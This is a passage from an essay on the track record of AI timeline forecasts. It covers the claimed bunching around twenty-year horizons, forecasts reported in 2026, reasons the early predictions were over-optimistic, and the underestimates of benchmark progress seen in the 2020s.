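Müller and Bostrom also report a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The question was how soon, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 3 of the 123 voters chose 11 to 25 years, while 50 chose more than 50 years and another 50 chose "never". Simulating "every aspect" is a very demanding standard, but if the voters had a habit of predicting "twenty years", more than three should have chosen that range.

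### How strong the bunching is

Whether 34 per cent is a high share for horizons of 16 to 25 years depends on what one would expect without any bunching. An even spread over all horizons from 5 to 100 years would be a poor comparison, because few people distinguish between 85 and 90 years as carefully as between 5 and 10. As an illustration, suppose instead that each doubling, such as 5 to 10 years or 10 to 20, gets an equal share. The horizons are then spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the share from 16 to 25 years is

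ln(25.5 ÷ 15.5) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 5) = 0.50 ÷ 3.00, or about 17 per cent.

The extra half-years allow for forecasts given in whole years. By this standard, Armstrong and Sotala found 21 such predictions in their "expert" group, where about 10 would be expected. The group's 62 forecasts weren't independent, since several people appear more than once. If they had been, chance would produce an excess this large less than once in a thousand times.

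People also like round numbers. If they answer only 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, everything from about 14 to 32 years becomes 20, and the expected share rises to 27 per cent, or 17 predictions, which would explain most of the excess. If they also use 15, 25, 30 and 40, the expected share is only about 15 per cent, and rounding would explain none of the excess.

Armstrong's coding may also have added to the bunching. Whenever he treated "within forty years" or "within fifty years" as a range, the midpoint was 20 or 25 years. He started from the popular saying that AI is always 20 to 30 years away, then settled on a slightly earlier range after seeing that it fitted better. Choosing a range after seeing how well it fits makes any bunching look stronger.

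His later count, by field, shows much less clustering around twenty years. Under the same illustration, 33 per cent of horizons should fall between 10 and 25 years. The overall figure was 36 per cent, and the figure for AI researchers outside AGI was 27 per cent. AGI researchers and futurists probably have a mild preference for about twenty years, but the evidence for a general law is poor.

In another piece for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser offers a weaker version of the idea. People with no sense of when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because ten years feels like the soonest reasonable date when nobody can see a clear path to it.

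### When a constant horizon is reasonable

Even if forecasters had always said "twenty years", they might have had good grounds. If each year brings a 3.4 per cent chance of success, whatever has happened before, the chance of twenty failures in a row is 0.966^20, or about one half. A forecaster in 1960 would then give even odds of success by 1980, and if nobody had succeeded by 1980, would be right to give even odds of success by 2000. Physicists likewise give an old radioactive atom the same expected remaining life as a new one. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* accepts, for similar reasons, that unchanged horizons are weaker evidence against forecasters than they seem.

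But the physicist knows the atom's chance of decay, while nobody knows the yearly chance of success in AI. Each year of failure is some evidence that the problem is harder than people thought. A forecasting model published by Open Philanthropy therefore lowers the estimated chance after every failed attempt. In one simple version, a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1 in 30 a year lowers it to 1 in 80 after fifty years of failure. The date by which success is as likely as not moves from 29 years away to 79 years away.

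More researchers and faster computers have the opposite effect, because they raise the chance of success in each new year. The horizon stays constant only if the two effects roughly cancel out. They could easily do so for a decade, but if the horizon stayed constant for fifty years, habit would be a more likely explanation.

The resemblance between failed forecasts and the rest is misleading for a different reason. Until human-level machine intelligence exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. Suppose three people each make a forecast in 1980, 1990 and 2000. One always predicts it in 10 years, another in 20 and the third in 30. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts have. Ten-year forecasts are a third of the total but half of the failures.

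Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter horizons than the whole collection. If the two look the same, AI Impacts argues, the older forecasters must have differed from the newer ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. With only fifteen failures, neither inference is very secure. But forecasts that are too late can't be counted as failures until the machine exists, so until then a list of failed timeline predictions will contain only optimists. Tao's date of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, for example, looked sensible until November 2026.

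### Horizons in 2026

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasts for the RAND Corporation in early 2026, found that the predicted dates had moved closer in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The table compares their figures with some earlier ones. The figures for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, come from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the If Anyone Builds It website.

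| Asked in | Who | Date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |
| 2021 | Metaculus | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | Metaculus | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | Metaculus | 2033 | 10 |
| Early 2026 | Prediction markets and computing models | 2030s | 4 to 13 |
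| Early 2026 | Some leaders of AI laboratories | 2027–2030 | 1 to 4 |

The 2023 survey's 24-year horizon falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but the predicted dates have moved earlier. The researchers' date moved by 13 years between one survey and the next, and the Metaculus date moved by 16 years in two years. If forecasters were saying "twenty years" out of habit, the horizon would stay fixed and the date would move later each year.

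Forecasters had some reason to move their predicted dates earlier. If Anyone Builds It notes that people with excellent forecasting records gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year. If AI progress repeatedly comes sooner than forecasters expect, they ought to predict earlier dates.

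The exact dates are less reliable than their direction. In 2023 the researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is long for machines that would by definition be better at every job, even allowing for some delay between inventing them and using them everywhere. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question alone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

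The laboratory leaders' horizons of one to four years are the furthest from the supposed twenty-year pattern. The leaders have an interest in exciting investors, so their dates may well be too early. But one explanation for the twenty-year pattern was that it let forecasters sound relevant without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers, and such short horizons don't protect them from that risk.

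Anthropic's forecast has the earliest deadline. The company predicted "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by about early 2027. A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the prediction and thought it unlikely. By December 2026 the prediction looked much stronger for mathematics than for ordinary freelance work.

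## Why the early forecasts were too optimistic

The reasons the early forecasts failed affect whether today's short timelines deserve the same distrust. If a permanent habit of AI researchers misled Simon and Minsky, their successors probably share it, but if the two men lacked information that people have now, their successors may do better.

### A first success and a first step

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy". Mitchell recounts that Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that AI had been moving along a continuous path since its first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress towards full intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

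The Georgetown translation demonstration fits this well, because ordinary Russian posed problems that its chosen sentences had avoided.

Chess is an exception to the first-step fallacy. Programs improved fairly steadily from schoolboy level to world champion, largely by searching faster, so the early ones were first steps. The perceptron was arguably one too, although a machine that could only tell left from right looked very much like a dead end. A forecaster at the time could see that a program had succeeded but not how far its method would go. The fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt a predicted date, but it doesn't help anyone find a better one.

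### What people find hard

People find chess hard and seeing easy, and many researchers assumed that machines would too. In a 1983 account quoted by Muehlhauser, Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Simon held that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, which is about how long a person needs to recognise their mother.

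According to Moravec's paradox, seeing and moving are harder for machines than reasoning. Overlooking this could explain why Papert's 1966 vision project allowed weeks for work that took decades. It does not explain Simon's 1960 forecast about human work, because Simon already expected this difference and was still decades too early about reasoning.

### Names that promise too much

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he objected to researchers calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, because they assume what they need to show and may mislead themselves most of all. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding.

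Misleading names could explain the optimism about expert systems, since the property developer whom Roger Schank met had apparently taken the word "expert" at face value. They don't explain the optimism about machine translation, because "translation" was a fair name for what the programs produced and anybody could read the results, yet the predicted dates were still far too early.

Hopeful researchers may also choose hopeful names, so the names could be a result of optimism as easily as a cause. McDermott believed that people in other fields had equally bad faults. If so, bad naming can't be the whole reason AI researchers in particular got their dates wrong.

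### Computation and data

A 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, the computer Minsky was willing to bet on in 1961, and companies train today's language models on machines far faster than the phone. Researchers in 1961 also couldn't have trained a network on billions of sentences, because very little text existed in a form that computers could read.

Slow computers are probably the best single explanation of why success took so long. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 was trained with a method from the 1980s, which was of little use for such a task until computers were fast enough.

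The Fifth Generation project is the clearest exception. It nearly reached the speed its planners wanted but produced no machine that could converse. More computing power helped only people who had a method that could use it.

### Planning without feedback

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that managers estimate project lengths quite well when they are not directly involved. They also distinguish "grind", which takes only work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well, but hardly anyone can say when a new idea will come. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight.

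Lenat expected to build Cyc in about ten years, and that forecast fits the planning fallacy. The project looked like long but routine work, but nobody had worked out how the program would later learn by itself. DARPA's speech programme doesn't fit, because its Harpy system met the programme's target on time.

Planners of ordinary projects find out how wrong they were when the project ends. Forecasters of human-level machine intelligence seldom get that feedback, and psychologists have studied how its absence affects expert judgement. Daniel Kahneman, known for research on faulty intuition, and Gary Klein, known for research on the skill of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must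 have had a proper chance to learn them.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. The same person can be reliable at one task and poor at another, as with weather forecasters, who predict temperature better than hail. Confidence does little to distinguish sound intuitions from mistaken ones, because both feel the same.

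People predicting when machines would reach human-level intelligence had no known cues, because nobody had seen it happen, and little feedback, because someone who forecasts twenty years ahead gets one or two results in a career. Armstrong and Sotala went through a longer list of conditions that favour experts and found that only one, the expectation of some errors, clearly helped here. An AI researcher could therefore be an expert on programs and have no special skill at predicting dates.

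Kahneman and Klein take their definition of intuition from Simon, who wrote in 1992 that it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". His 1957 predictions were not expert intuitions by that definition, because he had no earlier cases to recognise.

The lack of feedback also helps explain why chess forecasts improved once programs had ratings. But a lack of feedback alone should produce errors in both directions, including pessimistic ones like David Levy's about chess. It is a better explanation for why the forecasts were unreliable than for why most of the famous ones predicted progress too early.

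### Sponsors and newspapers

Money and publicity can make forecasts too optimistic. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A group that promises more than its rivals may win the grant, and the next group then has to promise even more. Newspapers add to the exaggeration because a thinking machine makes a good story.

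The explanation that forecasters were optimistic because they wanted funding fits the perceptron, which the Navy announced to the press before the machine existed. It doesn't fit Turing's 1950 forecast well, because he published it in a philosophy journal and didn't ask any sponsor for money there.

### Mitchell's four fallacies, five years on

Mitchell groups several of these explanations into four fallacies:

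1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.
2. Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.
3. Wishful mnemonics describe what programs really do.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain.

The fourth is her term for the assumption that intelligence doesn't require a body, emotions or a social life. She cites research suggesting that people build even abstract ideas on bodily experience, and she doubts that matching the brain's computing capacity and adding the right software would be enough.

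Progress since 2021 has made many of her examples outdated. She listed holding a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and one of her examples of the first fallacy was the description of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". Later models of the same kind converse, write programs and prove theorems. She also criticised Geoffrey Hinton's remark that networks were a few orders of magnitude too small to understand documents as people do, and that the hardware people would fix this. Larger networks now handle documents far better, whether or not this counts as understanding. She wrote that nobody knew how to capture common sense in machines, but networks trained on text now do well on most tests of it.

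Her examples that involve a body have lasted better. Driverless taxis work in some cities, but housework remains difficult for robots. This gives some support to her argument about the fourth fallacy, though language models have no bodies and can do much that she thought would require more than a brain. Her defenders could reply that the models learned from text written by people who have bodies.

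She also warned that a test's name can mislead, since a program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. The warning still holds for models in 2026, which get excellent marks on many tests but do much less well on ordinary freelance projects.

### The cautious and the silent

Some of the apparent optimism comes from later writers' choice of quotations. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level machine intelligence might arrive. He suggests that most researchers may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. Licklider gave a very wide range, and John Pierce called speculation about the future "good clean fun" and said he did not know what was going to happen.

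Claude Shannon was the most impressive of the cautious forecasters. In 1961 he told the same panel as Pierce that attempts to simulate thought had so far had only "qualified success". He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. This is a good description of a neural network. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time without a breakthrough in brain research. He thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

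But Shannon was not always so careful. Mitchell quotes a 1961 film in which he confidently expects laboratories to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. If that means a robot with roughly human abilities, the lateness ratio is at least 4.3, even allowing the full 15 years. He may have meant something simpler. Or he may have spoken more freely to a film audience than to colleagues, which would support the publicity explanation.

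Selective quotation explains part of the field's reputation for optimism. Two in five of the researchers polled in 1972 expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years. But selective quotation doesn't excuse the forecasts that people did make. McCarthy said at the Dartmouth workshop's fiftieth anniversary that AI had been harder than "we thought", so at least some founders really were optimistic.

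### The opposite error in the 2020s

In 1963 Shannon warned that forecasts are usually too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially. His warning fits many forecasts of the early 2020s.

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. He describes the forecasts in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9 per cent on it, and the forecasters expected 52 per cent in 2025. The score reached 50.3 per cent in 2022, which one forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, had thought extremely unlikely. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that experts, including Steinhardt, had also underestimated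 progress. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following year, which were close.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Some forecasters were specialists and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were equally accurate overall, but that both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Open Philanthropy likewise found that Metaculus users in a tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

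Between 2016 and 2022, the errors in AI researchers' forecasts shifted toward dates that were too late. Katja Grace asked 352 researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, and she repeated the survey in 2022. The writer Scott Alexander checked both surveys in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 forecasts had proved too early for six milestones and too late for six, while the 2022 forecasts had proved too late for nine and too early for none.

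The "none" means little, because the second group's earliest date was 2024, so no date could yet have proved too early. But eight of the 32 milestones arrived when the researchers had given them less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so soon. If their probabilities had been right, at most about three would have. ChatGPT reached five milestones three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. Others had been reached before the survey began, so some respondents were out of date.

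Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, and chose about the same number six years later. The typical predicted date moved three years further into the future between the surveys.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scored the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
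|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
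| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were close overall, with one clearly too low and one somewhat too high. Respondents underestimated revenue, and the starting figure, which was several months old, explains part of that error but not most of it. They also overestimated how much the public would worry. The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

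AI forecasts are therefore not always too early, and the forecasts of the 2020s show that it is risky to correct every one by adding years. In 2016 the researchers' median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066, but AI did it by May 2026. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long as he said, and stretching the 2016 forecast by the same factor would have moved the date to 2216. The forecasts of the 2020s don't show that human-level machine intelligence will come sooner than people expect, because most covered only a few years and had a measured score to extend, which are much better conditions for judgement than Simon had.
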